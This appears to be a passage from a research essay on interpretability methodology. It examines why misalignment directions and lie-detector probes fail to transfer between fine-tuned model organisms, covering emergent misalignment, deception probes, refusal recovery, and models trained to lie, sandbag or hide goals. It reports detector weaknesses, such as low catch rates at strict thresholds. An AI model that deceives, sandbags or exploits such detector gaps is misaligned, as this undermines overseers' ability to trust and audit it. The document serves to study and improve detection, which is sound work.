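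Much of the support for the argument comes from the ablation experiment in Olmo, where removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment in the medical model. But the experiment has only three conditions, and the full design would need all the cells below.

| Direction removed | Medical model | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.48% | Missing |
| Medical | 1.30% | Missing |
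| Insecure code | 15.28% | Missing |
| Random | Missing | Missing |

The medical direction works in its own model, but nobody knows whether the insecure-code direction works in its own. Nobody has run the reverse test either, which would remove the medical direction from the insecure-code model. The evidence is therefore one failed transfer, which is only half of a double dissociation.

The missing random ablation matters too. Removing a random direction probably wouldn't triple misalignment, since doing so during generation barely changed it in Nadaf's experiment. But the insecure-code direction, unlike a random one, might carry a large part of every activation, in which case removing it could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to misalignment.

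The form of ablation makes this more likely, because it removes everything along the direction $r$, including any part that is the same for all text. Suppose activations average 40 units along $r$, and misaligned answers differ from aligned ones by 2. Removing the direction then mostly pushes every activation by about 40 units, far more than the difference of interest. One could instead remove only the variation around the average activation $\bar h$:

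$$h'=h-\big((h-\bar h)\cdot r\big)r$$

If misalignment still rose, a large constant push couldn't be the cause. It would also help to test more questions, because Li and colleagues used the eight-question evaluation suite from the original work on emergent misalignment, and one or two of those questions could account for much of the rise.

### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf's evidence for a shared mechanism begins with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no misalignment training. The model processed the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations over its tokens reflected the description of the speaker rather than the words of the response. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine,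 finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions for each domain.

The resulting persona subspaces overlapped across domains by an average of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. All six pairs of domains, including those with code, scored between 0.479 and 0.545. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high overlap is not unique to persona subspaces. But the shared persona directions were mostly distinct from the shared style directions, with an overlap of 0.182.

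Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length made none misaligned. These results are strong evidence that the subspace can produce broad misalignment.

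These results are weaker evidence that the subspace is the specific mechanism behind misalignment. The model from which Nadaf removed the subspace also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data (giving bad advice), so it had nothing to generalise. The removal may have stopped it from representing any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

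The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues and Nadaf both find similar directions in models trained to give bad advice. The 0.90 agreement between Nadaf's three organisms covers medical, financial and sports advice but not insecure code. The evidence for code comes from an ordinary model processing code after a description of a reckless speaker. Li and colleagues examined a model trained on insecure code, and that model might never have learned to use the persona subspace.

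Nadaf fine-tuned models on insecure code, but only 1.8–5.2% of their answers were misaligned. Models trained on the same code with an educational framing reached 4.5–8.0%, so comparing these models couldn't settle the question. The first training step gives a small hint, because on 69% of prompt groups it pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers for insecure code than for the educational version. But a first step on harmless chat pushed the model further in that direction than insecure code did.

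### Which explanations survive

The models may use different mechanisms, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The cosine similarities could be low because two equivalent vectors contain different inert parts, and the ablation tests only one swap.

A correlation with output format explains the cosines better. If the insecure-code model often answers with code when it is misaligned, its direction would partly represent the difference between code and prose. Format may also be more than a spurious correlate, because the type of task seems to affect where misalignment appears. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned models on misaligned answers for one subject and one task (such as tutoring), then tested them on other combinations. Misalignment mostly persisted when the subject changed but fell sharply when the task changed. A model trained on code might therefore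 use the same mechanism as the medical model but activate it in different situations.

The insecure-code direction may also be weak in its own model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the training with different random seeds and found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Li and colleagues' Olmo model did misbehave at least sometimes, since its score for evil answers varied by an average of 58.7 points out of 100 when they added random tokens to the end of the original eight questions.

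That doesn't show that the extracted direction captured the behaviour. In two other models trained on insecure code, Li and colleagues tested whether the misalignment direction could predict how random tokens changed the evilness score. The correlation was 0.69 in Qwen3.5-27B but −0.06 in Gemma-3-27B. If Olmo's direction predicts as poorly as Gemma's, its failure in the medical model isn't evidence about mechanisms.

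The most useful missing experiment would take place in the insecure-code model, and it should be fairly cheap because Li and colleagues have released their models. A researcher would remove the insecure-code direction, the medical direction and a set of random directions, one at a time. There are three main outcomes:

- If only the insecure-code direction lowers misalignment, the double dissociation is complete and different mechanisms become much more likely.
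- If the medical direction lowers misalignment, the models share part of a mechanism, and the insecure-code direction was probably a poor measure of it.
- If neither direction lowers misalignment, the insecure-code direction has failed its native control and its cosine with the medical direction means little.

The first outcome would still leave format as a possible cause, so the researcher would have to repeat the swaps with both directions extracted from the same prose answers. For now, format probably explains much of the difference in cosines, while the rise to 15.28% has no good explanation.

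### Nearly perpendicular vectors that still steer

In a draft posted on LessWrong, Hunter reports another set of low cosines, from six misaligned fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors formed three groups. The cosine was 0.853 between two medical models from different research teams, 0.746 between the finance and sports models, and 0.412 between two models trained on profane or malicious responses. The average medical vector was at 100.2 degrees to the average vector from the profane and malicious models. Hunter concludes that these are independent mechanisms.

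The steering results don't fit that conclusion well. If the mechanisms were independent, vectors should fail to transfer in both directions. Vectors from the profane and malicious models were 57–64% effective in the models trained on bad advice, while vectors from the bad-advice models were 12–15% effective in the profane and malicious models. This transfer shows that nearly perpendicular vectors can still affect similar behaviour. Hunter acknowledges that it needs an explanation and suggests that the vectors may affect shared components later in the network.

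The angles may be misleading too. Hunter chose the most effective layer for each model, so some of the vectors may come from different layers, and coordinates need not match between layers. This might help explain why the medical vectors had so little in common with the finance and sports vectors, even though Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between medical and financial directions. Extracting all six vectors at the same layers would be an easy way to check.

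### One kind of deception or several

Two organisms may also deceive people in different ways, for example if one tells outright lies and the other conceals information. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They wrote pairs of system prompts for 16 kinds, from white lies to forgery, and trained a probe on each pair in Gemma 2 9B. The probes classified activations from the same factual statements by whether the model had received an honest or a deceptive instruction.

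On ten test datasets, a probe trained with a general instruction to deceive had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the choice used the test results, so luck may account for part of the gain. Luck doesn't account for all of it, because the probe that came first on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

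Grouping the probes by how closely their scores agreed across all the test examples produced five clusters. One consists of control probes trained on harmless behaviours such as joking and role-play, and another contains only the probe for counterfeiting. The remaining 15 deception probes form three clusters, with average within-cluster correlations of 0.85, 0.53 and 0.59. These three clusters don't establish three mechanisms, since clustering will divide almost any set of probes into groups, and two probes can disagree because their prompts brought in different correlates of deception.

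Natarajan and colleagues came closer to testing for a double dissociation by generating a dataset for each kind of deception and running every probe on every dataset. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance. But many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a shared signal for deceptive intent. The results suggest some specialisation alongside a shared component. Evidence for separate mechanisms would be a pair of probes that each detect their own kind of deception and miss the other's, even when the prompts and topics match.

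The researchers also trained a native probe on each of the ten original datasets, and nine of these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. A general probe's failure on these datasets therefore doesn't mean the activations lack a usable signal. But the native probes may have learned the topic or format of their datasets, so their success doesn't show that each dataset contains a different kind of deception.

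### When behaviour returns after an edit

A model can sometimes recover a behaviour after researchers block the original route, which is the clearest reason to expect several routes to one behaviour. Nadaf describes two attempts to prevent misbehaviour during training by penalising its internal signs. In one, by Chen and colleagues, the model came to represent the unwanted trait along other directions. In the other, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, misalignment returned in the second pass through the data. A known direction may fail in a target model that was trained against it, even though the model still has the behaviour.

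A behaviour that returns after an edit doesn't always use a new direction. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to stop them writing to the persona subspace, then added the persona direction to its activations in increasing doses. Misalignment began to rise at the same dose as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. The edit had left the mechanism largely intact, so a transferred direction could still have worked.

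Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied recovery more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They edited the weights of five models to suppress the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a general dataset in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect.

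Fine-tuning restored only about 1% of the weights' original strength along the refusal direction, so it hadn't simply reversed the edit. It changed the weights more along that direction than along random ones, but the changes were nearly perpendicular to the original pattern. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning and different data, the average refusal rate stayed at 7%, so whether refusal recovers depends on the training.

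Glass and colleagues conclude that refusal returned through other pathways, but they didn't trace those pathways or test whether the original direction still controlled refusal. A second ablation could test this. If removing the original direction from the activations stopped the fine-tuned model from refusing, the model would be reaching the same direction by another route. If it kept refusing, the next step would be to extract a new refusal direction and remove that instead. If the refusals then stopped, that would suggest a different direction was producing the same behaviour. If they continued, a distributed change would be more likely.

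## Running the checks in order: lie detectors on models trained to lie

The order of the checks matters because failing one can make the results of others meaningless. If the labels are wrong, for example, a layer sweep only finds the layer that best fits the wrong labels. It makes sense to start with the checks that take little work or could overturn the most other results. Tests for a different mechanism come last because they take a lot of work and mean little until every other check has passed.

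### The order

1. Run the source and native controls and check the labels. Good evidence that the target has the property can take weeks to collect, but wrong labels spoil every later score.
2. Check the threshold or the strength. For a probe, this only requires computing AUROC from scores the researcher already has. A steering vector needs a dose-response curve in the target.
3. Sweep the layers and token positions with both the native and the transferred direction. This needs new activations but no new examples, and it can reverse a verdict, as it did for one of Luikham's transferred probes.
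4. Test for correlates, using benign twins, matched formats or source data in which the correlate varies. Someone has to write new examples, so this takes longer.
5. Test the map on control concepts, or check that the coordinates match if the vector was simply copied. A direction fitted in the target itself can skip this step.
6. Test for a different mechanism by swapping directions both ways, with random directions as a baseline, and then repeating the swaps in newly trained organisms.

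A test can have several faults at once, so it is worth rerunning the original transfer after each fix. Some fixes also undo earlier ones. For instance, a new layer needs a new threshold or steering strength.

Most people will compute AUROC before they check the labels because it takes so little work. That does no harm as long as nobody interprets it until the labels are checked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why labels for deception are so hard to trust. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, while a poker player bluffs to make the other player believe something false. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector for strategic deception should ignore those answers.

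Smith and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the prompt to give the model different beliefs about its situation, then checking whether its behaviour changes to match. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests the whining is only a learned habit.

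### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected result of each check if one explanation is true and nothing else is wrong. "Stays low" and "recovers" describe the transferred direction.

| Explanation | Native direction | AUROC or strength sweep | Layer and token sweep | Correlate balanced in source data | Control concepts through the map | Swaps both ways | No single check separates it from |
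|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target lacks the property, or labels are wrong | Fails, or learns the topic | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Transfer | Nothing valid to swap | Different mechanism |
| Wrong threshold or strength | Works | Recovers | Little change | Little change | Transfer | Both work once reset | – |
| Wrong layer or token | Works at its own layer | Stays low | Recovers | Stays low | May fail too | Both work once reset | – |
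| Direction learned a correlate | Works | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers | Transfer | Both can fail | Different mechanism |
| Map loses the direction | Works | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Fail, if equally hard to carry | Both fail | Different mechanism |
| Different mechanism | Works | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Transfer | Each works only in its own model | Missing property, correlate, map |

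All three pairs marked in the last column include a different mechanism as an explanation. People usually want to establish this explanation, but it predicts no recovery anywhere, so any fault the checks miss will look like a different mechanism.

If the native probe scores well by learning the topic of the supposed lies, wrong labels can look like a different mechanism. To tell the two apart, we need independent evidence of what the model believes and a test of the native probe on examples that share a topic.

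A correlate can look like a different mechanism because balancing the source data only removes correlates that someone has thought of. Balancing topics won't help if the correlate is answer length. Building several source directions from very different datasets makes an unknown correlate less likely, since all the datasets would have to share it.

To test the map, the researcher needs control concepts that are as hard to transfer as the misbehaviour, and these are difficult to find. If the direction transfers after the researcher refits the map on texts that include related behaviours, the old map caused the failure.

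### From prompted lies to trained ones

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a benchmark that includes both prompted lies and lies from fine-tuned models. According to Cooney and colleagues, two established kinds of lie detector had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. A result like this rules out few of the explanations in the table, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold and the labels may be wrong.

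Cooney and colleagues examined the labels in one of the benchmark's settings, which uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A model may be lying if it answers a question correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly under a harmful one. They had another model check the answers marked as correct for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. The checking model also makes mistakes, but if those 34% were not lies and looked just like honest answers, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.83.

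They then ran their own test on the 13 organisms whose beliefs they had checked, using three detectors that don't rely on reading the model's reasoning:

- The Apollo probe is a single-layer version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe.
- Did-You-Lie learns from answers about which country a city is in. System prompts tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. The probe reads the model's yes or no when someone asks whether it lied.
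- The unrelated-questions classifier uses no activations. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes over no.

In the prompted test, models gave about 5,000 answers to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. In the trained test, the researchers asked each organism about its hidden behaviour and about behaviours it didn't have. They had refitted the detectors in every organism, so there was no map to check.

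These are the medians, with the share of above-chance performance that each detector kept:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | Share kept | AUROC, prompted → trained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 → 0.52 | 6% | 0.91 → 0.75 | 61% |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 → 0.65 | 48% | 0.87 → 0.75 | 68% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0% | 0.93 → 0.62 | 28% |

The starting points are a little uncertain because the prompted medians, which Cooney and colleagues describe as coming from the same models, don't match their separate results for the two base models. Did-You-Lie scored 0.93 and 0.88 on those models, and unrelated questions scored 0.76 and 0.80. Did-You-Lie may therefore have lost more balanced accuracy than the table suggests, and unrelated questions may have lost less.

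### Labels and thresholds

All three detectors worked on prompted lies, so the source control passed. The labels are also better than in most earlier work. A judge that read the organisms' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this result is partly circular, because they had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

A strict native control is still missing. It would train a probe on some of an organism's own denials and test it on the rest. If the topics were controlled, the result would show how much signal one layer contains, giving a ceiling to compare 0.75 with.

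The threshold accounts for a lot of the fall in balanced accuracy, but not because Apollo's scores must have shifted. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, which is strict. If scores for lies and honest answers follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means that the two averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags exactly 1% of honest answers then catches 8.5% of lies, so

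$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{0.085+0.99}{2}\approx 0.54$$

The best possible threshold would give 0.68. Apollo's 0.52 is roughly what a strict, correctly placed threshold would produce with this much signal.

Did-You-Lie had the same AUROC as Apollo but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Under the same assumptions, it must have flagged at least 13% of the honest answers to reach that score. Most of its lead over Apollo in balanced accuracy therefore seems to come from a looser threshold, although Cooney and colleagues describe it as retaining the most signal. The calculation is rough because it uses medians over different organisms, but it shows that two probes with the same AUROC can have very different balanced accuracies.

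A lie-detection competition in July 2026 produced a more extreme example. It tested detectors on three model families, including fine-tuned versions, and EleutherAI, a participating research group, published the baseline scores. On one validation set, the competition's version of Did-You-Lie had an AUROC of 0.854 on Qwen models but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. By the same calculation, a well-placed threshold would have raised balanced accuracy to about 0.77.

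No threshold could have made the same detector work on the other two families. Its AUROC was 0.491 on Nemotron models and 0.338 on Gemma models, where it tended to rank lies below honest answers. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on a wider range of datasets, and each reversed significantly on at least one new dataset. A reversal like this suggests that the probe tracks something correlated with lying, and that the correlation has changed. It also shows the risk of generalising from model organisms built on a single family, as all 13 of Cooney and colleagues' were.

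### Prompting the base model to do the same thing

The test on models trained to lie differed from the test on prompted models in two ways. The trained models falsely denied things about their own behaviour instead of giving wrong trivia answers, and their lies came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Either difference could have worsened the detectors' performance.

Cooney and colleagues separated the two with a prompted version of the gender organisms. They gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the organisms' system prompt, and it followed the prompt and told the new kind of lie without any fine-tuning.

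The two detectors that failed on this version were Apollo, whose AUROC fell to 0.68, and unrelated questions, whose AUROC fell to 0.65–0.70. Apollo did slightly worse here than its median on the trained organisms. The new kind of lie was therefore enough to make both detectors fail. Fine-tuning may have done further damage, but it isn't needed to explain their failure.

Did-You-Lie kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90–0.93, so it could detect this kind of lie. Fine-tuning is therefore the most likely cause of its drop on the models trained to lie.

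That drop is easy to exaggerate, because the 0.65 is a median over all 13 organisms, while the 0.85 comes from one behaviour in one base model. Hollinsworth and colleagues later read Did-You-Lie's scores off a chart in the original paper and got an average AUROC of about 0.83 on the trained gender organisms. On gender denials alone, fine-tuning lowered its AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.10. Its average on the four organism types adapted from *AuditBench* was lower, at about 0.74, but the prompted control didn't cover those behaviours, so the kind of lie could explain much of the loss there.

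"Fine-tuning" also covers several rows of the table. It might have changed how the model represents lying, changed which layer works best, shifted the scores, or produced denials that the model doesn't believe to be false.

Another possibility is that the probe relied on an instruction. Did-You-Lie was trained on lies that a system prompt had requested, and the gender prompt also tells the model to deny what it knows, but the trained organism gets no such instruction. The probe could have learned to recognise answers that follow an instruction to deny something, and that signal may be weaker when the model denies things because of its training. Detecting the system prompt alone wouldn't have separated the lies from the honest answers, because it was present for both.

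One could test this by restoring the trained gender organism's original system prompt. If Did-You-Lie's AUROC returned to 0.90 or more, the fine-tuned weights would still support the signal, and the missing instruction would explain the drop. If it stayed near 0.83, the changes from fine-tuning would be the more likely cause.

### The same organisms with a different probe

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on seven of the same organisms, the ones built on Qwen 3.6 27B. The median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Like Cooney and colleagues, they trained a separate probe for each organism and kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. Most other things differed:

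| | Did-You-Lie | FIBS probe |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B only |
| Training data | The organism's own answers about cities, under instructions to be honest or lie | 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, mostly written by other models |
| Probe | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens of the last exchange |
| Text it reads | The yes or no after "did you lie?" | The denial itself, with the reasoning still visible |
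| Questions about the hidden behaviour | 40 to 78 per organism | 51 to 99 per organism |
| Honest answers for comparison | Replies to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Truthful denials of the other organisms' goals |

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated how much of the 0.19 gap came from the probe's architecture by comparing the larger probe with their single-layer linear probes, whose median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. The larger probe's advantage was 0.21 over the worst layer, slightly more than the whole gap, but only 0.09 over the best layer, which leaves up to about 0.11 for other causes.

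The figure that applies depends on how well Did-You-Lie's layer, which was chosen on prompted lies, suited the trained lies. Changing the layer alone moved the simple probes' results by 0.12, more than half the gap, so there is good reason to run the layer sweep before looking for deeper explanations.

"Architecture" also combines several changes, because the larger probe reads more layers and more tokens and is nonlinear. The nonlinearity may matter least. In another test on all eight organisms, with the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, averaging linear probes over six layers gave a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the larger probe.

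Hollinsworth and colleagues isolated the effect of only one of the remaining differences, the source of the questions. It had little effect, as the median was 0.93 on questions released with the organisms and 0.95 on questions the team wrote.

Training data is a plausible explanation. The earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, yet their scores on the same test differed by far more than 0.11.

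The visible reasoning is another possible explanation for the gain, and on some organisms it may account for most of it. The table below gives average AUROCs for each group. The last row averages the scores Hollinsworth and colleagues report for each organism with its reasoning removed.

| Probe | Four *AuditBench*-style organisms | Two gender organisms | Maths sandbagger | Median of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
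| Did-You-Lie | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FIBS probe, reasoning visible | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| FIBS probe, reasoning removed, follow-up added | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Without the reasoning, the FIBS probe is much better on the *AuditBench*-style organisms, about level on the gender organisms and worse on the maths sandbagger. Its gain on the *AuditBench*-style organisms therefore doesn't depend on visible reasoning, but its gain on the gender organisms may well. The user's gender often appears explicitly in those organisms' reasoning just before the denial, and a probe trained on contradictions within a transcript should detect that easily.

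Did-You-Lie probably had less of this help, because Qwen's standard chat format removes earlier reasoning when the user asks a follow-up question. The model organism could still reason again before answering yes or no.

An even simpler detector raises doubts about how much the probe matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it favoured the admission over the denial. This detector needs no training or activations, yet its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.91, the same as the larger probe's with the reasoning removed. On the two gender organisms it scored 0.97 and 0.96, well above the probe.

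A small follow-up experiment would be to run the same self-report score on Cooney and colleagues' questions and control answers. If it also reached about 0.91 there, Did-You-Lie was probably missing information that the organism nearly reveals in its self-reports. If it fell to about 0.75, the control answers were probably harder, and the two studies' AUROCs aren't directly comparable. A fuller version would train both kinds of probe on both training sets and test each combination on both sets of questions. Both groups have released their data, so this should be feasible.

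The 0.75 thus depended on Cooney and colleagues' instrument as well as on the models. Concluding from it that trained lies leave only a faint trace would have been wrong for at least the *AuditBench*-style organisms. The 0.94 doesn't show that trained and prompted lies share a mechanism, because the FIBS probe could be using the reasoning text or the topic of the questions. The probe also scored 0.745 on true denials by bird-labs, so an AUROC well above 0.5 doesn't require a lie.

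The detectors are still unreliable despite the higher AUROC. With the reasoning removed and a false-positive rate of 2%, the FIBS probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. It caught only 17% of the lies from the organism that subtly promotes itself, despite an AUROC of 0.90. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a detector as one tool in an audit and using it to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has goal G". The FIBS probe could be useful in an audit, but these results are far from supporting such a claim.

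### Wording a verdict

A report of a failed transfer should describe what the researchers tried, which explanations they excluded and by what check, and which ones remain. It should state whether they copied the direction, mapped it or refitted it, since this determines which explanations were possible. It should also give the layer, tokens and threshold or strength, how they chose them, and the native and random baselines with intervals. Checks should be reported with specific results, such as "The probe flagged 4% of benign answers on the same topics" rather than "We checked for topic", so that readers can judge how good each check was.

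In their paper, Cooney and colleagues write that the degradation of Did-You-Lie (DYL) is "consistent with being caused by fine-tuning". In a summary on the forum LessWrong, they make the stronger claim that the prompted control "isolates fine-tuning itself as the thing breaking DYL". The evidence supports only the paper's claim, because the control covered one behaviour in one base model, and the trained organism lacked an instruction that the prompted one had.

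In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. They offer three possible explanations: the model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, some of the supposed lies may be reflexes, or the prompts may have changed what the model believed. They sensibly leave open which is right. They also report that about 25% of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, which helps readers judge the last two explanations.

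In one caption, they make the stronger claim that the poor transfer indicates the detector learned surface features instead of a deeper concept of deceit. That may be true, but if the labels mix lies with reflexes and changed beliefs, there may have been no single concept for the detector to learn.

Naming the result that would change the verdict also helps. For Did-You-Lie, restoring the system prompt in a trained organism could rule out one explanation, and a layer sweep on separate trained lies could rule out another.

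It would be an overclaim to conclude from the June experiment that lie detectors fail on models trained to lie because fine-tuning gives those models a different mechanism for lying.

A supported conclusion would be: "Did-You-Lie probes we refitted in each of 13 organisms had a median AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, compared with 0.87 on prompted lies. Refitting rules out a bad map, and the fall in AUROC rules out the threshold as the only cause. Other possible causes are the choice of layer, the probe's design and training data, the missing instruction to lie, wrong labels, and a different mechanism."
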